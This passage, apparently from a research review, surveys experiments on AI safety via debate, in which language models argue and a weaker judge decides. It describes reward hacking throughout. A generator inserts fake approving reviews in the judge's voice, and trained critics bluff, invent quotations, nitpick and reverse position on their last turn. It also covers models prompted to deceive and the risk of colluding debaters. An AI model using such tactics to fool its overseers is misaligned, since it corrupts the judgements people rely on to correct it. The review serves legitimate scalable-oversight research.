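A rating lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of debates, and a lead of 400 points to winning 91%. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater two separate ratings, one for when it defends the correct answer and one for when it defends the wrong answer. The gap between the two measures how much being right helps that debater.

Using a single rating assumes that a debater who does well against some opponents and on some questions will do about as well on others. The rating also depends on the judge. When Khan and colleagues changed the judge, the same debaters received different ratings.

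More importantly, the definition of skill counts anything that helps a debater win. Khan and colleagues asked debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and found that longer arguments earned higher ratings because the judge preferred them, so they imposed strict word limits. Without those limits, a debater that had only learned to write more would have counted as more skilled.

The definition is practical because researchers can calculate a win rate without knowing the right answer. It also doesn't commit them to the view, which Moulton criticised, that success against an opponent is the test of good reasoning. They measure judge accuracy separately, so they can discover when a higher win rate doesn't make judges more accurate.

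### The first attempts

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train language models to debate. The debaters were versions of Anthropic's Claude 2, and each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Another model judged how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. Training rewarded the winning argument by that margin and penalized the losing argument by the same amount. Radhakrishnan trained the debaters on 1,586 questions and tested them on another 500.

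The debaters got better at winning, and best-of-N selection improved them further. But the judge was not clearly more accurate with higher-rated debaters. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. However, Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers, and these figures pool debaters of all strengths, so the rise reflects a better judge. A second judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge must have learned something about evaluating arguments. The debaters quoted about as much of the story at the end of training as at the beginning.

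Khan and colleagues found a clearer trend the following year without training any debaters. They made 20 debaters from four language models by using best-of-N and by having a model criticise and then rewrite an argument. With the strongest debaters, judge accuracy reached 76% for a language model and 88% for people, compared with 48% and 60% when the judges had only the question and the answers. With consultancy, accuracy was 54% and 78%.

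Higher-rated debaters also made the judge more accurate when they debated copies of themselves. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. Among consultants, the same kind of selection helped those defending wrong answers more. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, which developers had already trained to be honest, argued well for correct answers from the start, which left more room for selection to improve arguments for wrong ones.

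Two features of the experiment make these trends harder to interpret. The choice of language model affected a debater's rating more than the selection methods did, so the trend for debate is partly a comparison between weaker and stronger models. The trend for consultants may also be partly due to a gullible judge. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Since those consultants were wrong in half of their cases, the judge couldn't be more than 60% accurate.

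Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on nine tasks in 2024, with 128 questions from each. On three reading tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, debate again beat both consultancy and a judge answering alone, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest model. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks, but it had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone.

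The results on the text-only tasks without a hidden passage varied with the judge. GPT-3.5 was significantly more accurate after reading a debate. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse, but it was judging debates between copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues found that higher-rated debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate, and that the trend was less clear on tasks without a text hidden from the judge. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments, which is supposed to approximate training, improved a debater's rating but didn't significantly improve judge accuracy. They considered this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. They suggested that the judges may have been at a disadvantage, since developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge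 debates.

### Training an 8B model to win

Arnesen and colleagues also used the hidden stories, but trained a much smaller debater, Llama 3 8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate 564 speeches by human debaters and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo. They then trained it on debates against itself in two rounds. Each round added 7,512 pairs of alternative speeches, scored by the judge's final confidence.

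The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two texts. The standard method records only which text is better. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use how much better it was. If the judge's confidence is C₀ after one speech and C₁ after the other, their method trains the model to prefer the first speech with probability

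P = σ(7(C₀ − C₁)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The target is 0.80 when the confidences are 80% and 60%, but only 0.59 when they are 65% and 60%, so the model learns little from near ties. In a preliminary comparison, this method produced a stronger debater than the standard one.

Arnesen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4-Turbo to judge by imitating human verdicts from earlier experiments, and did not train it on the new debaters' speeches. The ordinary version was overconfident and sided with consultants 72% of the time before they had been trained to persuade it. The trained judge was more sceptical, which made consultancy a harder baseline to beat.

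The test used 433 questions, none of which overlapped with the training transcripts. Before self-play, the debater won 31% of its debates against versions from other stages of training. The final version won 67%, and it beat the version from before self-play 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training also made consultants more persuasive, with the judge siding with them 36% of the time at first and about half the time at the end, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

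The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, on both easy and hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues called a question easy if the debater, before self-play, chose to defend the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right on 82.5% of easy questions and 65.7% of hard ones after reading a debate.

### What the debaters learned

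The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories than they had before self-play. The consultants quoted 70% less, although their results varied so much that this drop was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

Arnesen and colleagues think the difference arises because an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a well-supported one. A debater that only asserts its claims can lose to one that quotes the story, but a consultant has no rival, so repetition may be enough to persuade the judge. They didn't test whether the extra quotation caused the rise in accuracy, but an experiment by Khan and colleagues makes this plausible. Their judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Free argument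 gave the debater on the wrong side more opportunity to lie.

The debaters might instead have learned tricks that worked only on the judge that trained them. To check, Arnesen and colleagues showed the debates to a second judge, GPT-4o, which had no special training. Across the stages of training, debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so more of what they had learned seems to have been specific to the first judge. However, both judges were OpenAI models and may have had weaknesses in common, which a debater could exploit to do well with both.

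### How little the replies added

In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, debate works because each side can refute the other's false claims. Arnesen and colleagues tested how much refutation mattered by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy. The percentages are averages over all stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one answer | 68% |
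| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer, judged separately before the two verdicts are averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, by consultants who can't see each other's arguments | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, where each debater's second speech can reply to the other's first | 77% |

Of the nine points between single consultancy and debate, four came from hearing a case for each answer and three from reading the two cases together. The other two came from everything else that distinguishes debate, including the replies. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues had found that extra rounds didn't help the judge, and in Khan's experiment they made weaker judges less accurate.

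Arnesen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The debaters may not have refuted each other effectively, or the judge may not have used their refutations. The debaters were small models, so better ones might give the judge more useful arguments.

Their one-turn experiment separates the effect of training from the effect of the format. A one-turn debate looks the same to the judge as a one-turn double consultancy, since both consist of two speeches by models that haven't seen each other's arguments. The only difference is how the models were trained. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both kinds of model. From the halfway point onwards, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant. Training to compete for the judge's verdict had made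 the debaters' speeches more useful, even without rebuttals.

In this experiment, the opponent mainly supplied a rival case that made weak evidence easier to recognise. Defenders of the Adversary Paradigm usually claim a different benefit, that opponents find mistakes.

Criticism may matter more on other tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, again without training any of the models. A generator proposed an answer, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the judge could see the problem and the answer. Adding a critic to consultancy helped the judge in three of five model pairings. In those three, the judge's score, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

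In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's argument without checking it. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference in any pairing, so an objection can be useful even if debating it further isn't. But Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the generator, so it didn't have to attack answers it assessed as correct.

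### What a hidden text can and cannot show

Hiding the story gives researchers a clear knowledge gap between debater and judge, and an answer key to check the verdicts against. But anything that reveals part of the story is also likely to help the judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, note that a judge answering alone has less information than one who has read a debate full of quotations. A better score after the debate may show only that the quotations were informative. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that every judge, even the weakest, did best when it simply read the text.

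Consultancy is a weak comparison too, because half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing the two methods. A judge who believes everything a usually truthful model says will be highly accurate, but the model would earn just as much by lying. They propose measuring the reward for honesty directly, as

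log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the model's answer when the model argues for the truth, and p(false) is the probability when it argues for a falsehood. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is zero.

When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the two probabilities add up to one, so this measure and the judge's confidence in the correct answer rise and fall together. The criticism therefore doesn't undermine the four-point rise for debate, but it makes the comparison between 77% for debate and 68% for single consultancy less informative about which method rewards honesty more. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small experiment with 100 school mathematics problems, in which only the stronger models could use a calculator. They found that debate rewarded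 honesty more than consultancy did, and that the reward was larger with more persuasive debaters.

The software that checks quotations also gives the judge evidence that neither side can fake, which few real disputes offer. Khan and colleagues concede that without it, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. Even genuine quotations can mislead. In one debate that Arnesen and colleagues reproduce, the debaters disagree about why a family is travelling together. One says that they are missionaries and quotes a character who looks forward to having many children in a new community. The other says that they want to make money and quotes a grandfather boasting about his fortune. The software can confirm that both quotations are genuine, but it can't determine which one answers the question.

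Experiments that hide the story from the judge also don't test whether debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning, which may be the more important problem with very capable models. Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the original gain came from finding evidence rather than from helping the judge evaluate it.

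Later experiments without hidden texts have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no improvement. The gain from debate was large, but final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

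Model judges in the same study didn't benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. Carro and colleagues didn't train the debaters either, so their results can't show how the judge's performance changes as debaters learn to win.

Experiments may also exaggerate the natural advantage of truth, because most debaters began as models trained to be honest. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. They reduced the problem by adjusting the instructions and choosing plausible wrong answers, but they couldn't say whether debate would work with models willing to deceive. If a debater argues badly for falsehoods because of its earlier training, the judge may do well without being good at detecting lies.

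Michael also points out that these experiments show a supervisor can become more accurate, whereas debate training is meant to produce models that give accurate answers themselves. Debaters with assigned sides can't learn to do that, but the generator could when Kenton and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in 2026.

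## What do models learn when reinforcement learning rewards winning a debate?

In 2026 two teams used reinforcement learning to train a generator and a critic on mathematics problems, usually with a weaker model as the judge. In both experiments the generator became more accurate, while the critic learned to attack correct solutions as well as wrong ones. Wells and colleagues found that their judge made more mistakes as training went on, but Kenton and colleagues found that theirs stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one.

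### A better generator and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, for both roles. They gave it the harder questions from MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. Their main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

The researchers tried two forms of debate. In the shorter one, the generator gives a solution and the critic responds. In the longer one, the generator then defends its solution and the critic replies again. For comparison, they also trained the generator without a critic, using rewards from either the judge or an answer key. They expected accuracy to be lowest with the judge's rewards alone and highest with the answer key.

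Answer accuracy on unseen problems rose in all four cases. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate scored between the floor and the ceiling. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the four results were too close to tell apart. A critic had little to add, because that judge could distinguish right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training began.

Judge accuracy, by contrast, fell. In the longer debate, the Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly.

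The transcripts suggest why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for example by complaining that it wasn't a complete proof. Wells and colleagues call these "spurious critiques". In the longer debate, the critic also learned to start by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then call it incorrect in its last turn. Agreeing first presumably left the generator with nothing to rebut, and it had no turns left to respond when the critic changed its position.

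Wells and colleagues blame two rules of the game. The critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has no incentive to be honest about a correct one. It also speaks last in both forms of debate, so nobody can expose a false objection it makes in its final turn. They suggest penalising critiques that the generator can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously, but they don't know whether these changes would keep working under further training.

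The researchers present the experiment as an illustration. The published curves come from one run of each method, although their other experiments looked similar. They hoped for a positive result and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the generator alone. They also didn't test how much each part of the debate contributed, for example by comparing the trained critic with one that doesn't learn.

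### How a generator can improve while losing

A generator can keep improving while the judge rejects many of its correct answers, as long as its wrong answers do even worse, because the algorithm compares each solution only with other solutions to the same question. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each question and subtracted the generator's average reward across them from its reward in each debate.

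Suppose a share q of the eight solutions are right, and that right solutions earn an average reward of a and wrong ones an average of b. The overall average is qa + (1 − q)b. Relative to that average,

a right solution scores (1 − q)(a − b), and

a wrong solution scores −q(a − b).

Both scores depend on the difference between a and b, not on how high either is. In a hypothetical example, half the solutions are right. If the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a right solution scores +0.40. If a critic lowers those rates to 20% and 5%, the score for a right solution falls to +0.075. Training still favours correct answers, but the signal is less than a fifth as strong, and chance variation in the verdicts hides more of it. If the critic could get every solution rejected, the difference would be zero and the generator would learn nothing.

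A developer who wants only good answers might tolerate a dishonest critic. Kenton and colleagues, for example, plan to give users the generator's first solution and discard the rest of the debate, so they accept a lying critic if its attacks improve that solution. However, the same model is both generator and critic, so the weights that learn to solve problems also learn to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) to future work.

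### What the generator learned without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They used half the problems for training and kept the other half for testing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

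When the judge alone set the reward, answer accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The generator had learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, as if they had already approved its solution. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments, and by 60% nearly all did. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

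Kenton and colleagues reproduce a solution to a problem about a secretary's in-box. During the day, a boss adds letters 1 through 9 to the top of a pile, in order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. The correct count is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might type it after some of the others.

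After its calculation, the generator added an imaginary review in which "Bob can't find flaws" and the judge follows every step. Bob was the name for the critic, which this version of the training didn't have. The generator then predicted an "Easy win". The judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted the answer.

To track such failures, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which a judge can't raise by accepting everything. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. The coefficient is

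(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 75 of 100 answers are right, and that the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 90% and its coefficient is 0.73. The generator then learns to impersonate the judge, which now accepts 74 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The generator's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, although it solves no more problems. Judge accuracy falls only to 79%, but the coefficient drops to 0.34 because the judge now rejects just 5 of the 25 wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling coefficient as their sign of reward hacking.

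Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues helps explain why the generator learns to exploit the judge so readily. They repeated the training with a fifth of the problems. A generator rewarded by the answer key then did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had trained on. When the judge supplied the reward, the gap between rewards on training problems and new ones was smaller. They suggest that mathematical skills are specific to certain questions, while the same weakness in the judge may be exploitable on all of them.

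### What a critic changed

With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed steady for much longer. The generator's accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

| Source of the reward | Peak answer accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and the answer key. The improvement is only two percentage points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

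The results after the peak matter more, because developers would use debate on tasks without an answer key, where they couldn't see accuracy start to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop. They would be likely to train past the best point, and would lose much less accuracy by doing so with a critic than without one. But training with a critic is slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch of training data improved the generator's solutions.

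The impersonation and other tactics aimed at the judge did not appear when the generator faced a critic, although the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Arcadia Alignment saw a similar benefit from a critic on programming problems, without any training. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect.

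The critic learned two main tactics. The first was to point out steps that the generator really had skipped or failed to justify. In one debate, the generator had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and it assumed that a certain sum could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out that, at that bound, an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one real solution. The judge checked this and rejected the answer.

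The other tactic was nitpicking, such as complaining that a question didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. These objections seldom won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but the critic's reward is its share of those votes, so swaying even one earns 0.125. Conceding that a correct solution is correct will probably earn nothing.

The critic also directly attacked valid mathematics. In a problem about a geometric sequence, the generator found both possible values of x and checked a special case separately. The critic called this contradictory and claimed it left the solution unproved. The judge worked through the algebra and correctly dismissed the objection.

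Kenton and colleagues tried to prevent this behaviour through the critic's instructions. Their standard prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, and told it to confirm correct solutions. An alternative prompt told it to give the strongest evidence against every solution. Early in training, the critic often conceded, and its behaviour depended on the prompt. Late in training, it rarely conceded and nitpicked in the same way under both prompts.

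The researchers matched generators and critics from slightly different stages of training to see when each role stopped improving. The critic seemed to improve for about the first quarter of training and the generator for about the first 40%. After that, win rates were fairly stable. They found no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies and dishonest tactics return.

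### Comparison alone did not help

In Arnesen and colleagues' debates about stories, seeing two rival cases helped the judge more than the replies did. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar on mathematics, showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding the generator for the one the judge preferred. They hoped a correct solution would make an incorrect one easier to recognise. Instead, the generator learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

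The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the judge in the mathematics experiment could already see the whole problem, so a rival had no hidden text to quote. Two attempts by the same generator may also contain the same tricks, and neither addresses the other's errors. On these problems, a second text seems to have helped the judge only when its writer had an incentive to attack the first.

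Asking the generator to write in short numbered steps didn't help either. Its accuracy peaked lower and later fell faster. In preliminary debates, Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn, and a version that allowed draws. These did no better than training without a critic, so they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. They give few details of these trials, so this conclusion is less secure than their main result.

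### Limiting the critic to 150 words

All of these gains depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In preliminary experiments without this limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. As the formula above implies, a generator learns little when the judge rejects both right and wrong solutions.

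They therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The limits applied only to the text the judge reads, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly well under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic wrote more aggressively, with bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. In some critiques, it insisted in capital letters that a solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

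Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the critic's advantage to moving second. The generator has to write a solution that will withstand any attack, while the critic can read the solution and tailor its attack. They see some value in this because it forces the generator to be very convincing, but they concede that a short limit may stop the critic from explaining a subtle error well enough for the judge to understand.

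### A weaker judge and an extra reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. They expected the judge to be unable to solve most problems itself and to depend more on the debate.

The critic responded mostly by bluffing. It invented quotations from the generator's solution, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Most of its valid criticisms identified copying mistakes. The judge could have checked the quotations against the solution, but the critic swayed it easily. The weakened judge was still more robust with a critic than without one.

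Letting the generator reply to the critique helped further. The judge's coefficient fell more slowly, and the generator became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. In one debate with the weakened judge, the critic asked the judge to look carefully at a derivative but didn't identify an error. The generator replied that the derivative was standard and right, and the judge accepted the solution, which was correct.

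In its replies, the generator also resorted to bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. But the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had after a critique alone, and the generator's first solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but say they had hoped for better behaviour in the later turns.

Based on these runs, how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. The weakened judge with an extra reply started with a lower coefficient than the normal judge with a single critique, but the two declined at similar rates.

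### Instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to deceive the judge by solving each problem correctly in private, then writing a convincing solution with a subtle mistake and a wrong final answer. At first it followed these instructions, though often clumsily. Some solutions jumped to an answer that the working didn't support. Others revealed the plan, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

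The generator's accuracy started much lower than usual, but training raised it to a similar peak. By late in training, the generator had stopped following its instruction to deceive and was solving the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving a problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The reward thus overrode that instruction, as it had overridden the critic's instruction to be honest.

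The recovery also happened when the generator faced the judge without a critic, so debate doesn't fully explain it. As in the main experiment, though, the judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic. With the weakened judge and no critic, the deceptive generator learned to exploit the judge more slowly than an ordinary generator did. The researchers think the deceptive one first had to unlearn its instruction, which took about a fifth of the training.

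In a further test with the weakened judge, they told the critic to mislead as well, by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. Early on, it often missed obvious errors or accepted them. Later it invented arithmetic mistakes and other flaws. Training did not correct this, which is what one would expect given the critic's reward. The judge became less reliable than with an ordinary critic, but the generator reached about the same peak accuracy.

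Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that prompting a model to deceive is a mild test of whether debate training can remove deception. Deception learned during earlier training might be harder to remove. They also note that debate requires both sides to try to win. Two models that were already badly misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, and these experiments began with models that weren't trying to do that.

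### Rewarding the critic for the truth

If the problem is that the reward never favours agreement, one fix would be to reward the critic for being right. Kenton and colleagues tested this in two ways, using the answer key and a generator with fixed weights.

First, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems, so the model can learn the difference. They then rewarded the critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, which meant supporting right solutions and refuting wrong ones. The critic improved only slowly. The judge may have tended to keep its first assessment, or its verdicts may have varied too much for the critic to learn which arguments worked.

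The result counts against the idea that honesty is the easiest way to win. Kenton and colleagues conclude that persuading a judge of the truth about a flawed solution seems considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. The remedy also requires known correct answers, which would be unavailable where debate is most needed.

The judge's task may be part of the difficulty. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, but a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. So even after the critic exposes a real error, the judge may have to solve the whole problem to reach a verdict. The original case for debate assumed the judge would have to settle only one small disputed point.

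### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and critic | Qwen3-30B | A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on the critic | 768 tokens per turn | 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Who speaks last | The critic | The critic, or the generator if it may reply |
| Accuracy when the judge alone sets the reward | Rises | Rises, then falls |
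| Judge during debate | Rejects more and more right answers | Stays reliable for much longer |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process, so 768 of them come to several hundred words.)

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH questions and recognise correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. The critic had little left to learn about solving or criticising, so it could gain mostly by becoming more persuasive. The Gemini model still had to learn to do both tasks.

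This is at most part of the answer. When Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit, their critic came to dominate the judge on harder problems that the model had not mastered. The two rules that Wells and colleagues blamed don't explain the difference either. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the critic also gained only from rejection and had the last word, yet it did not come to dominate the judge. Those rules give the critic a reason to mislead, but whether misleading the judge works depends on how much the critic may write and how well the judge can check it.

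The judge's strength probably matters too. In the Gemini experiment, the critic's bluffing was worst with the weakened judge, despite the word limit. In the Qwen experiment, the stronger judge deteriorated more slowly than the Llama judge.

The instructions to the judges also differed. Wells and colleagues asked their judges for one of three verdicts on the quality of the whole solution, and they wonder whether different instructions would have reduced the exploitation. A complaint that a proof is incomplete is relevant to the quality of a solution even when the final answer is right, but it is less relevant for a judge who only decides whether the answer is correct.

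Finally, Wells and colleagues describe how the judge changed over a debate run, while Kenton and colleagues compare the judge in debate with a judge that has no critic. A judge can get worse during debate and still do better than it would have without a critic, so both findings can be true. In the Qwen experiment, the generator's accuracy also kept rising without a critic, so there was no collapse for debate to prevent.

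Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, and Carro and colleagues still call preventing this an open challenge. A 150-word limit works for competition problems, where a critic can often identify the decisive error in a sentence or two. In a long proof or a research report, a critic might need far more space to explain a real flaw, and it could use that space to mislead the judge.

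## Which errors of human and AI judges could a debater exploit?

A debater can exploit any error that a judge makes regularly enough for training to reward. In experiments, manipulative rhetoric has changed people's verdicts, and language models have accepted wrong answers because they came with a plausible explanation. Most of these experiments show only that a weakness exists. Two studies from 2026 show that training finds weaknesses in model judges, but in both, the trained model had no opponent to expose what it was doing.

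### Random and systematic error

Random errors vary from one reading to the next, so they tend to cancel out over many readings. If a judge has an independent 70% chance of reaching the right verdict each time it reads a debate, the majority of eleven readings will be right about 92% of the time. A judge with systematic errors might always be right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest. It is also 70% accurate, but taking the majority of eleven readings would not improve its accuracy.

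Random judging errors add noise to the reward, which slows training but doesn't favour any particular behaviour. A systematic error rewards a debater every time the debater triggers it, so training makes the triggering behaviour more common, and an error that was rare before training can become frequent.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists possible sources of systematic error in people, including limited attention, prior beliefs, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues count biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

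A low error rate would not be enough to make a judge safe. In a post for UK AISI, Irving considers the assumption that a judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, and asks whether this means the questions people normally meet or the ones on which debates end once the debaters have learned to play well. Trained debaters might steer their debates towards strange questions that the judge mostly gets wrong. A judge who errs on 1% of ordinary questions could therefore err on most of the questions it has to settle. Developers can see where the debates end, but they still have to assume that the judge is reliable there.

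### Rhetoric in detective debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can shift people's verdicts. They used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of the story had suspected most. Each side spoke three times. The 369 participants, recruited online, each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

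Four of the debates were ordinary. In the other 64, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's later speeches to exploit one of four tendencies: giving too much weight to the first information received (anchoring), overlooking fallacies, trusting technical language, and preferring longer arguments. They did this equally often for the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

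They modelled the probability that a participant chooses side A as

P(A) = σ(α + βX),

where σ again converts a number into a probability. X is 1 if side A uses the rhetoric, −1 if side B uses it and 0 if neither does. The shift towards the side using the rhetoric is then

½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)].

The estimated effect of the rhetoric was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This is half the change in a side's share of verdicts when the rhetoric moved from one side to the other, so the full change was about 17 points. The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, so the experiment shows that the rhetoric worked overall but not which kind worked.

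The study's design makes the effect hard to generalize to real debates. The researchers first showed every rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the rhetoric and none moved away. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and ordinary jargon or padding might do less. The longer speeches also gave an extra supporting reason, so some participants may have responded to that reason rather than the length.

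More importantly, the other side's speeches were unchanged from the ordinary debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues conclude that rhetoric can influence judgements even when an opponent can respond, but the opponent here was answering the original speeches, so it could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. In debate training, an opponent would have an incentive to do both.

Judges may discount a debater's rhetoric when they notice it. After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias in the debate. The 30% who correctly identified the side using the rhetoric had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, people who had just rejected a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

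Accuracy also varied with speaking order. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won 59% of the time even when it was wrong. Each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so these figures compare two stories with two others, which may have differed in difficulty. Participants who said they had focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who explained their verdicts.

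Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues told their models which rhetoric to use. They say they did not study whether such strategies emerge through training.

### Inattention and prior belief

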